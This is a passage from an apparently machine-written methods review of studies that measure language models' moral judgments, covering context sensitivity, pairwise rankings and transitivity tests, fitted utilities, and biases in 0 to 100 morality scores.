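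The effect size (partial eta squared) is 222.49 / (222.49 + 489.01), or about 0.31. The published value is 0.171 because of the same miscalculation that turned 0.12 into 0.050 for theme. The 90 degrees of freedom are also puzzling. With 18 groups (six themes times three lengths), they imply 108 data points, but the 54 averages per model that the researchers describe would make 324. The averages themselves are safer to rely on, and are converted here from percentages to points.

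| Framework | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 89.7 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Virtue | 90.2 | 87.5 | 85.6 |
| Utilitarian | 84.1 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Deontological | 80.5 | 82.4 | 81.5 |
| Libertarian | 65.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| All outcomes | 82.0 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

The overall drop is only 2.4 points, which is smaller than an effect size of 0.31 might suggest. The differences between frameworks matter more. Libertarian scores fell by 7.6 points from short to long texts, while utilitarian scores rose by 2.7. Virtue scored highest in the short texts, care in the medium ones and utilitarianism in the long ones. Although the margins at the top are small and the researchers didn't test whether length affects frameworks differently, a conclusion about which framework models favour shouldn't depend on the length of the texts.

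Phi-4 was the only model that scored utilitarian outcomes highest overall, and this result comes entirely from the long dilemmas. In short and medium texts, its care average was slightly higher than its utilitarian average. In long texts, its care average fell to 74.6, while its utilitarian average stayed at 87.0.

O'Doherty and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to length, with a drop of 6.2 points from short to long texts, compared with 2.1 for other models. Their figures for individual models don't support this conclusion. The average for DeepSeek-R1 fell by 4.0 points and the average for o3-mini rose by 0.7, while GPT-4o and Phi-4, which are not reasoning models, each fell by more than 5.

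The researchers suggest that models give higher scores when a dilemma contains less information. But they changed length and content together, since a 300-word text has to include facts that a 20-word text leaves out. If the longer economic dilemmas described the people who would go without, lower libertarian scores would reflect that description, not the length. A better design would keep the short text, add 280 words of morally irrelevant description in one version and 280 words of relevant facts in another, and compare all three.

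### When extra context should change the answer

A model should be stable under morally irrelevant changes to a dilemma but respond to relevant ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how far three kinds of addition to a dilemma move a model towards breaking a moral rule. They started with 302 difficult dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' collection, each offering a choice between keeping and breaking a rule such as "do not kill".

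In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The consequentialist version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family". GPT-4o drafted these versions and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The final set has 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational versions.

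They tested 22 models on these, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered each version 60 times, ten in each of the six question forms that Scherrer and colleagues had used. The shift is the share of answers that break the rule with the addition, minus the share without it. If a model breaks the rule in 30% of answers without the addition and 40% with it, the shift is 10 percentage points.

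Most shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and nearly all were towards breaking the rule. On the 108 dilemmas that had all three versions, the shifts averaged about 10 points for consequences, 6 for emotion and 5 for relationships. Models that mostly kept the rules in the plain versions shifted about as much as the rest. Turning on reasoning in two of the models made little difference, except that it reduced Qwen3-8B's shift for consequences from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

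Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a dilemma.

| Addition | Human shift | 95% interval | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8.3 points | 4 to 13 | 0.78 |
| Emotional | 10.5 points | 4 to 18 | 0.69 |
| Relational | 12.2 points | 5 to 19 | 0.76 |

Cohen's d here is the average shift divided by how much the shift varies between dilemmas. People therefore shifted in the same direction as the models, and by a similar amount. The researchers stress that relationships affected people most, whereas consequences had the largest effect on most models. However, the three intervals for people overlap so much that the order of the effects is uncertain. The instructions told participants to follow their first intuition, which may have weakened the effect of consequences. In addition, 86% of participants had a European cultural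 background.

A model that agrees with people on plain dilemmas may still respond to context differently. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often on the plain dilemmas, at 65%. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, but its answers shifted with context more like people's did for consequences (a rank correlation of 0.52) and emotion (0.61). With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, and most of the models' correlations were lower.

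Whether a shift is reasonable depends on what the added detail contributes. The prospect of further crimes is a new reason to act, and almost any moral outlook gives it some weight. The screams are a less clear case, because anyone could have inferred that hostages are terrified. A large shift may mean that vivid language changed the answer without adding a reason, though one could argue that the plain version understated the suffering. Moral theories differ on whether family ties should change the answer. Under care ethics, relatives deserve special concern, while an impartial utilitarian should give the same answer for strangers. The setting also matters, because partiality that seems natural in a parent would be a serious fault in a judge.

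Some individual results are easier to criticise. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning sleepless nights and anxiety completely reversed the answers of some GPT-4 and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, descriptions of agony changed people's answers but not those of most models. The researchers attribute the models' unchanged answers to safety training.

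The experiment lacks two controls that would help separate the effect of good reasons from that of mere suggestion. First, all the additions favour breaking the rule, so the results can't show whether an equally good reason for keeping it would have moved the models back. Second, as the researchers acknowledge, there were no irrelevant additions. The consequentialist and emotional versions are on average about 10 and 12 words longer than the plain ones, so some of their effect might come from the extra text. This is less likely for the relational versions, which are only one or two words longer. Before the experiment, a researcher should write down which additions ought to change the answer and in which direction, and include some that ought to have no effect.

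### Whose judgment to ask for

A model answering "How moral is this outcome?" makes a moral judgment, while a model answering "How would people rate this outcome?" makes a prediction that a survey can test. A model could score an outcome 40 for morality and correctly predict that people would give it 65 on average, without contradicting itself.

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how well models predict human moral ratings. They had 727 American adults rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half the scenarios came from earlier studies, and the rest were new versions that changed morally relevant features, such as how much harm someone caused or whether they intended it. Four models also rated the scenarios, and their ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 (GPT-3.5) to 0.97 (GPT-5).

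Such close agreement makes it hard to tell whether a model is giving its own moral judgment or predicting what people would say. A model that shared the average American's moral views would produce these ratings, and so would a model that had no views and predicted the average. Only scenarios where the model's own judgment would differ from its prediction can distinguish the two.

The difference is clearer when people disagree. A common way to simulate a population is to ask a model the same question many times and treat the answers as if they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues asked 500 times per scenario, then compared the answers with forecasts they requested directly, such as the proportion of participants who would choose each of the nine ratings, or the mean and standard deviation of the participants' answers. The forecasts were generally closer to the real distribution.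 Asking for proportions worked well with GPT-5 but poorly with GPT-3.5 and with Qwen-3-32B, which gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

Part of this improvement comes from changing the question. In the repeated runs, the model gave its own moral rating, while the request for proportions was explicitly about human participants. There is no reason to expect one respondent's repeated verdicts to spread out like the opinions of 727 people. A model that answers 3 every time may be giving a good verdict on a divisive scenario, even though its answers poorly predict how people's ratings are distributed.

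A second test in the same work is fairer to repeated sampling. The researchers used survey questions on family values from 32 countries and told GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 to answer as a randomly chosen participant. Repeated sampling still gave the worst match to the survey responses, and asking directly for the distribution of answers gave a much better one. Models evidently have information about human disagreement that their individual answers don't show. A narrow spread in a model's morality scores therefore isn't evidence that the model would predict that people agree on the question.

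Forecasts can also help researchers find badly written scenarios. Schröder and colleagues (2025) reported that models matched people poorly on reworded moral scenarios, one of which had a person rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. Dillion and colleagues found that people rated the reworded scenarios as more confusing than the originals, with averages of 2.70 and 1.45, and that people's moral ratings of the reworded ones varied more. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios. Adjusting for confusion and for the variation in human ratings reduced this difference to 0.44 (95% interval −0.21 to 1.08). Confusing wording probably explains much of the poor match, but the interval is too wide to show that it explains all of it.

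GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario had a correlation of 0.81 with people's actual ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5. A researcher could use such predictions to find unclear dilemmas before paying for a human survey. The models' confidence in their own moral ratings was much less useful. GPT-5's confidence was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with how far its rating was from the human average.

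In a study of a model's values, the prompt should ask explicitly for the model's own judgment. "In your own judgment, how moral is this outcome?" is less likely than "How moral is this outcome?" to produce a prediction of what people would say, though it still might. For comparison, researchers can ask the model in a separate conversation what average score American adults would give. If it scores the libertarian outcome 45 and predicts an average of 65, its score isn't simply a prediction of other people's views. If both numbers are 45, the score could be the model's own judgment or such a prediction.

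## Collecting a ranking: whole lists, pairs and the test for a consistent order

A researcher can ask a model to rank all the outcomes at once, or show it two outcomes at a time and build a ranking from its choices. Asking for the whole list takes far fewer queries, but only the pairwise choices can show that the model has no consistent order.

### Whole lists and pairs

A model can rank five outcomes in a single answer, with all of them presented together. But any ranked list is transitive, even one in random order, so its transitivity is not evidence that the model's preferences are consistent. A model that writes "care, virtue, utilitarian" has ranked care above the utilitarian outcome, even if it would choose the utilitarian one when shown only those two.

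Comparing every pair among n outcomes takes n(n − 1)/2 questions. Five outcomes take 10, or 20 if the model sees each pair in both orders. At 20 questions per dilemma, a study with 54 dilemma texts and ten runs, like that of O'Doherty and colleagues, would need 10,800 prompts per model instead of 540. The 16 values that Mahajan and colleagues compared give 120 pairs, and 500 outcomes give 124,750.

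A model that ranks outcomes by choosing between pairs can contradict itself. It might choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, which fits no order. Five outcomes form ten pairs, and the ten choices can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Only 5! = 120 of these fit an order, so a model choosing at random would still look consistent 12% of the time. The figure is 75% for three outcomes and 0.24% for seven, so a consistent order is very weak evidence against random choice with three outcomes but much stronger evidence with seven.

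Repeated lists can also hide a cycle. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes 30 times. Ten lists read care, virtue, utilitarian; ten read virtue, utilitarian, care; and ten read utilitarian, care, virtue. Care is above virtue in 20 lists, virtue is above utilitarian in 20, and utilitarian is above care in 20. Every list is transitive, but the majorities form a cycle, which is the voting paradox Condorcet described in 1785. Each outcome's average rank is 2, so a researcher who kept only the averages would report a three-way tie.

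Pairs and lists may also disagree without the model being inconsistent, because choosing between two options is a different task from ranking several. The number of options shown can make a large difference. GPT-4o often accepted the sanctity option when Jotautaitė and colleagues presented it alone, but rarely chose it from several. A researcher who wants to know which of five outcomes a model puts first should ask it to rank all five, shuffling their order between prompts, and use pairs on a sample of dilemmas to check that the model has a consistent order.

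### From pair results to an order

Counting wins is the simplest method. If care beats the other four outcomes, virtue beats three, and so on down to none, the counts 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the order. If instead care beats everything, the libertarian outcome loses to everything, and the remaining three form a cycle, the counts are 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0. The three equal counts look like indifference, although the model may have chosen confidently between each pair of those outcomes.

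The Bradley-Terry model also uses the size of each majority. It gives outcomes A and B positive strengths a and b, and assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is a/(a + b). Suppose a language model chooses the care outcome over the utilitarian one in 60% of answers, and the utilitarian outcome over the libertarian one in 80%. If the libertarian strength is 1, the utilitarian strength must be 4, because 4/5 = 0.8, and the care strength must be 6, because 6/10 = 0.6. The predicted share for care over the libertarian outcome is then 6/7, or 86%. An observed share of 85% would fit this prediction well, but 55% would fit it badly, even though the win counts would still give a consistent order.

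The Thurstone model reaches nearly the same prediction by another route. It assumes that the value of each outcome varies from one judgment to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the respondent picks whichever value is higher at that moment. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the denominator set to 1, the shares of 60% and 80% correspond to gaps of 0.25 and 0.84. These add up to about 1.10, which again predicts 86%.

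Both models always produce an order, so a researcher has to compare their predictions with the observed shares. If three outcomes form a cycle and the winner of each pair is chosen in 80% of answers, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair.

The gaps are also easy to misread. They measure how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, not how much better it judges that outcome to be. A model that always takes $101 over $100 would show a very large gap between the two amounts.

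### Do moral choices fit an order?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models' moral choices fit any consistent order. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they took six published one-sentence descriptions of violations. In one description, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), and in another, a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty).

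The researchers sorted the sentences into six blocks by how wrong people had rated them, with one sentence per principle in each block. They gave each model all 21 pairs in a block and asked it to answer with the number of the morally worse situation, then repeated the pairs with the two situations swapped. They took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token, rather than sampling answers, and rescaled them to add up to 1. This gave 12 choice sets of 21 probabilities for each model (six blocks in two presentation orders) and 60 sets in total.

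They applied three tests to every set.

- The weak utility model requires a single order that the model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 on every pair. A set fails if its majorities contain a cycle.
- The high certainty model requires the same, but with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.
- The general random utility model allows many orders. It requires that the 21 probabilities equal a weighted mixture of the 5,040 possible orders of seven principles, as if the model drew one order at random for each answer.

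| Model | Sets passed, of 12: single order at 0.5 | Single order at 0.9 | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

Confident models can easily fail the mixture test, although it sounds the most lenient. If A ranks above B in 99% of orders and B ranks above C in 99%, both are true in at least 98% of orders, so A must rank above C in at least 98%. A model that chooses A over C with a probability of 0.95 therefore fails, although it passes both single-order tests. Llama 4 did this in its third block. Conversely, probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A form a cycle, yet a mixture of orders can produce them. The 22% therefore doesn't mean that the other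 78% of sets were contradictory in the ordinary sense.

The 60% pass rate comes from a strict test. A set of seven principles contains 35 triads (groups of three), and a single cycle among them is enough to fail. Wasson and colleagues list every cycle they found, a total of 39 in 2,100 triads, or 1.9%. Deciding each pair by coin toss would make about 25% of triads cyclic. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had only one cycle. The test also treats a probability of 0.51 as a full preference, so some cycles may consist of near-ties.

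The order of the two situations was a bigger problem than cycles. Each of the five models was given each of the six blocks in two presentation orders, which makes 30 comparisons. In 26 of them, swapping the situations changed the ranking or the list of cycles. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three blocks, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none.

The clearest case is Grok's fourth block, where running over the squirrel ranked as the worst of the seven violations in one presentation order and sixth in the other, below cancelling a blind date on seeing the woman and below the bake sale. Both rankings passed the 0.5 test. Position bias can itself create a consistent order. If the pairs list the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and swapping the situations will reverse it. Llama 4's two rankings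 in the fifth block are exact opposites except for one pair of neighbours. Passing a transitivity test in one presentation order therefore doesn't prove that the model weighed the situations.

The experiment has two main limits. First, all five models ran with reasoning turned off, because the method needs the token probabilities before any reasoning begins. Reasoning might make the choices more or less consistent. The method also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic doesn't disclose their token probabilities. Second, human researchers assigned the principle that each act violates. A man who stops his wife from leaving home counts as a violation of liberty, but a model's choice may instead reflect the harm he does her. This doesn't affect the tests, which only check whether the choices fit an order, but it weakens any claim about which principle a model puts first.

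### What averaging hides and what it recovers

Because studies of moral choices commonly average over many items, Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, which came from six blocks and two presentation orders. With these averages, four of the five models now passed both the 0.5 test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and no other principle's rank differed by more than one place between models.

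The researchers call this an aggregation artifact. Gemini, for example, failed the mixture test in all 12 sets but passed it after averaging. If every set passes, the average must pass too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. But the average can also pass when no set does. On the 0.5 test, averaging can increase the number of cycles. Llama 4's averaged choices contained 11 cycles, although none of its separate sets had more than five.

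Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not of GPT-5.2, the most consistent model. Its averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both presentation orders, but in none of the other five blocks.

The averaged order may also reflect the models' agreement with people about how bad these 42 sentences were, rather than priorities among principles. Human raters judged the physical care violations worse than the loyalty violations in every block. Averaging the published human ratings by principle gives the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged ranking for GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that emotional care and liberty are swapped.

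Separating the two kinds of averaging would help. Averaging over the two presentation orders of one pair can cancel position bias without changing the question. Averaging over six blocks combines answers about different sentences and can hide real differences between them. Wasson and colleagues did both in one step, so their results don't show how many of the unstable rankings would have stabilized with averaging over presentation order alone.

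### Fitting utilities to hundreds of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came to a much more favourable conclusion about consistency. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a varied set of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They ran each prompt ten times in most experiments, and combined the answers from both orders of each pair.

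They then fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome a utility, μ, that is higher for outcomes the language model prefers. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been impractical, so they started with a random selection, fitted the utilities, and then chose further pairs of outcomes that had close utilities or had appeared in few comparisons.

More capable models gave more consistent answers. In randomly sampled triads, the probability of a cycle fell as scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of that probability was −0.79, and in the largest models the probability was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than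 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

The low cycle rate supports only the narrower conclusion that one scale describes most of these choices. A model that ordered the outcomes by how pleasant the news sounded would be just as consistent. The open-ended questions are better evidence that the utilities carry over to another format, but they still test the model's answers about a situation such as a fire, rather than its actions in one.

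The researchers' most striking results concern the distances between utilities. For each group of people, they obtained utilities for statements about saving different numbers of them and fitted a curve of the form U = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of people. They then calculated how many people from one group had the same utility as a given number from another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

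### A change of wording that shrank the gaps

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic reported rerunning the experiment with the released code. The original prompt offered, for example, a choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims from terminal illness, without mentioning what happened to the group the model did not choose. The critic added to the prompt that the 500 Muslims die in the first option and the 600 Christians die in the second.

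The critic found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at 6.2 American lives with the original wording and 1.7 with the fuller wording. The rate between atheist and Christian lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups in these examples (Nigeria, Japan, United States) stayed the same, but the distances between them mostly disappeared.

The critic suspected that the models were comparing pieces of news rather than choosing which group to save at the other's expense. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria also implies that someone there had malaria, which is rare and worrying. A model could rate this news below the same news from Nigeria and still value the two lives equally.

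The paper's first author replied that the team had meant the prompt to compare states of the world, not mutually exclusive rescues. The fuller wording describes different states, so the utilities should differ too. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this and that the models have no single utility function. He added that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when the models reasoned before answering.

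Under this reply, the measurements can still be valid, but they lose much of their moral interpretation, because utilities that describe whole states of the world don't show what a model would sacrifice to save someone. Outcomes written for a ranking should therefore describe what happens to everyone affected. In the invented dilemma of the dry wells, an outcome in which neighbours look after the sick and frail should also mention who goes short of water.

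### Why both results can be right

Wasson's team found that 40% of choice sets failed to fit an order, while Mazeika's found cycles in fewer than 1% of triads for the largest models. Much of the disagreement arises because one team counted sets and the other counted triads. If cycles occurred independently, even a low cycle rate of 1.9% would put at least one cycle in about 48% of sets with 35 triads, and a rate of 1% would do so in about 30%. The 500 outcomes of *Utility Engineering* contain more than 20 million triads, so a model with a cycle rate of 1% would have about 200,000 cycles and would fail a test that allows none. GPT-5.2, the most consistent model in Wasson's study, had two cycles in 420 triads, or 0.5%, which is in line with Mazeika's figure.

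The difficulty of the choices also matters, because easy choices seldom produce cycles. Most models should find it easy to choose between a kayak and an asteroid strike, but Wasson's blocks deliberately grouped violations of similar severity, where a small bias can reverse a choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few cycles in choices about money. It found that 95.7% to 100% of triads were transitive, depending on the model, and that position bias appeared mainly when the options were nearly identical.

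The two teams also treated presentation order differently. Wasson's team tested each order separately, so position bias counted against a model. Mazeika's team combined the orders, so a model that always answered "A" was counted as indifferent. The revised version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) defends combining the orders with an example. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. In this example, always answering "A" looks like a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Across many models, utilities fitted to the combined orders also predicted unseen choices better.

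This explanation is convincing for the car but less so for the squirrel. It would be odd for Grok to be indifferent between killing an animal on purpose and cancelling a date. More likely, its instant answer depended more on position than on content. Averaging gives 50% for both a considered tie and a failure to judge. Allowing ties would help distinguish them, though some models then choose a tie for most pairs.

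### One order or several?

A cycle could also mean that a model draws on several orders, each of them consistent, as in the example of the 30 lists. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea with seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared 50 people (whom should a self-driving car sacrifice?), 50 jokes, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both presentation orders.

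They began with a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly every model broke this rule by more than random noise around a single ranking would explain, even when the wording and presentation order stayed the same. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

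Chawla and colleagues say that this rules out any single order, but their condition assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The Thurstone model then predicts a preference for A over B in 92% of answers, B over C in 63% and A over C in only 74%. This breaks the stricter rule, even though the means put the three items in a single order. No Thurstone model of this kind can produce a true majority cycle like the one with the athlete.

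The researchers then fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley-Terry orders. On held-out pairs, the mixtures usually predicted choices at least as well as a single order, with the largest gains for the car dilemma and the half-lives. In the car dilemma, Gemma 4 31B needed only one order, which favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. A single averaged ranking of human answers to the same dilemma would have hidden a minority order. An order resembling Gemma's accounted for 59% of the human comparisons, and one that favored doctors and executives accounted for 26%.

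However, several orders do not necessarily mean several moral outlooks, because the mixtures also appeared in questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orders and 41st in its main one. That reflects confusion about Denver, and a moral mixture could likewise come from confusion about what a description means. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate orders exist inside a model. Their results are also compatible with 78% of sets failing Wasson's mixture test, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single order does without reproducing every probability exactly.

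### From single acts to whole people

A ranking of outcomes or principles is most useful if it predicts judgments about cases the researcher never asked about. Good and bad usually come together, as in a friend who may have lied once and helped many times. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's ranking of single acts predicts how it judges a person described by two of them.

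Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each made about 1,700 choices about which of two people was morally better. Each person was described by one of 229 acts. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every act starts at 1,000 points, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, with more points for an unexpected win. If the acts' ratings are R_A and R_B, the expected share of wins for A over B is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Elo assumes that the acts have a consistent order and doesn't test whether they do.

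The models then compared 160 people, each described by two acts. The sum of the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in the person's rating, on average across models. A researcher who knows how a model ranks single acts can therefore predict most of the differences in how it rates these people.

The rest was partly systematic. Some people combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as pulling a stranger from a burning car and having drinks with a colleague during work hours. Others combined two minor virtues, such as giving away a sandwich and pointing out an unpaid restaurant bill. The ratings of the two separate acts added up to almost the same average in both groups (2,119 and 2,120), but people with the extreme virtue were rated 35 points higher as a whole (95% interval 24.5 to 43). All ten models showed this difference, which is modest, since a 35-point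 lead means winning about 55% of comparisons instead of 50%.

Flaws in the ratings don't seem to explain the difference. An act that wins every comparison could be far better than its rating shows, which would make extreme virtues look undervalued in the single-act ranking. But the difference grew to 43 points when Zhang and colleagues removed the people described by acts that had won or lost every comparison. Twenty-five human participants were less sure than the models. On five comparisons of this kind, they sided with the models in 62% of choices (interval 49% to 76%), compared with 91% when one person's acts were clearly better.

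The study built all 160 people from only 20 of the 229 acts, one for each combination of five moral foundations and four levels from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. The intervals reflect variation in the models' choices but not in the selection of acts, so another 20 acts might give a larger or smaller difference. The selection also changed the ranking of foundations, even with the same models and question. Authority had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models when all 229 acts were included, but its average rank fell to 4.6 out of five with the selected 20. Care rose from an average rank of 3.7 to first place in every model.

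## Collecting a morality score from 0 to 100

Unlike a ranking, morality scores can show ties and distances between outcomes. A model can give two outcomes 88 each, or 88 and 87, which is nearly a tie. Scores also let a researcher distinguish a dilemma with one good outcome from a dilemma with four.

Besides equal steps, comparing such scores assumes that the ends of the scale mean the same thing every time. Otherwise, an 80 in one dilemma isn't comparable with an 80 in another. The comparison also assumes that everything that makes an outcome better or worse fits on a single dimension, yet a 60 might describe an outcome that is fair but cruel, or one that is only moderately fair and moderately kind.

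Some parts of an outcome may also affect its score more than others. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked students to rate how wrong it would be to commit two misdeeds, such as keeping a dime found in a phone booth and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog. The average of the two separate ratings predicted the joint rating well overall. But when one act was much worse than the other, the joint rating was usually closer to the worse act's rating than averaging would predict, and 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment showed this pattern. If models do the same, one harsh detail can lower the score of an otherwise decent outcome by more than averaging would predict. Zhang's ten models also departed from simple addition, by giving extra credit for an extreme virtue.

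### What 0, 50 and 100 mean

O'Doherty and colleagues describe their task as scoring each outcome from 0 to 100 "based on how moral it is". A model could take 0 to mean "no moral merit", in which case tying one's shoelaces would score 0. It could instead take 0 to mean "as wrong as possible", which would put tying one's shoelaces at 50, or take 100 to mean "nothing wrong with it", which would put it at 100. The libertarian average of 61 would indicate moderate merit on the first reading, near-neutrality on the second and a substantial fault on the third.

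Psychologists call a scale unipolar if it runs from the absence of a quality to a large amount of it, and bipolar if it runs between opposites. The numbers on a scale can change whether people read it as unipolar or bipolar. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes a 1991 experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and others gave people scales with the same verbal endpoints but different numbers. People chose the lower half less often when the scale ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, because the negative numbers suggested the opposite of the quality rather than just its absence.

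Jo and colleagues found something similar when models scored the toxicity of online comments. Their instructions defined the lowest number on every scale as "not toxic". The models put 12% to 22% of comments in the top third of decimal scales without negative numbers, but 47% to 52% in the top third of decimal scales centred on 0, apparently because they treated 0 as "not toxic" despite the instructions. For example, a mildly toxic comment that scores 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 should score −3 on a scale from −5 to 5. If a model gives it 2 again, the comment moves from 20% of the way up the scale to 70%.

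A researcher should define the endpoints in words and choose numbers that suit them. Morality has a natural neutral point between wrong and virtuous, so a scale from −100 to 100 would put neutral acts at 0. With a scale from 0 to 100, the prompt can state that 0 is as wrong as an action can be, 50 is neither right nor wrong, and 100 is as good as an action can be. Having the model score a few reference acts shows whether it follows these definitions. For example, if it gives tying shoelaces a 90, it isn't using 50 as neutral.

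The wording of the endpoints also affects how much of the scale people use. In Birnbaum's first experiment, the worst of nine categories was "seriously wrong". In the second, he moved that label to category 7 and called category 9 "extremely evil", and students used the worst categories less. The two experiments used different pairs of misdeeds, but the ratings differed even for pairs with similar predicted values. Similarly, a top label of "the best action imaginable" should leave more room than "moral" to distinguish good outcomes from each other.

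### Crowded scores and favourite numbers

Models often give high scores. The six models O'Doherty tested, for example, gave four of the five frameworks average scores above 81. If a model gives a decent outcome 90, it has only ten points left to show that another outcome is much better.

High, tightly packed ratings also appear when models assess research. *GUIDE* (2025) found that models gave higher average ratings than human reviewers and varied much less, with standard deviations of only about 0.3 to 0.5 points (variances of 0.10 to 0.26). *PRAIB* (2026) compared five models' ratings of papers with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings from DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen were so much higher that the researchers recommend adjusting them before using them in place of human ones. All five models also gave a 3 less often than human reviewers, who gave it 13.5% of the time, and one model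 almost never gave it.

Scores can also cluster in the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which examines models' scores in a clinical task, notes that several earlier studies found models avoiding both extremes. Jo and colleagues saw both patterns in the same models. The models placed 44% to 67% of news sentences in the middle third of a left-right scale but put most film reviews near either end of their scale. A researcher should therefore plot a model's morality scores before deciding how to correct them.

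Models are also biased towards particular numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers on several scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of them the maximum. Many of the answers were to mathematics problems and may have deserved full marks. But on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the same answers 7.0, which is 80% of the way up the scale. Many answers that had received full marks on the first scale therefore lost a fifth of them because of the model's bias towards round numbers.

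A model asked for scores from 0 to 100 may use only multiples of 5. If it also keeps most scores between 70 and 95, most of its scores take one of six values, so ties among five outcomes become common. Such ties are weak evidence of indifference. Rounding to the nearest 5 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 5/√12, or 1.4 points, to a single score, but only 0.3 points to an average over 18 dilemmas if the errors are independent.

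*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes several attempts to correct for a model's bias towards certain numbers. One divides the probability of each score by its probability when the input is empty, for example "N/A". Suppose a model gives 85 a probability of 0.50 and 80 a probability of 0.20 for a real outcome, but 0.40 and 0.10 for an empty one. The ratios are 1.25 for 85 and 2.0 for 80, so the corrected score is 80. This correction is harder to justify for morality than for grading, because a model might sensibly give an empty outcome a neutral score of 50, and it would treat that as bias.

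### Comparing a generous model with a harsh one

Suppose two models score the five outcomes of the invented dilemma about the dry wells. Centring subtracts each model's average score for the dilemma from each of that model's five scores.

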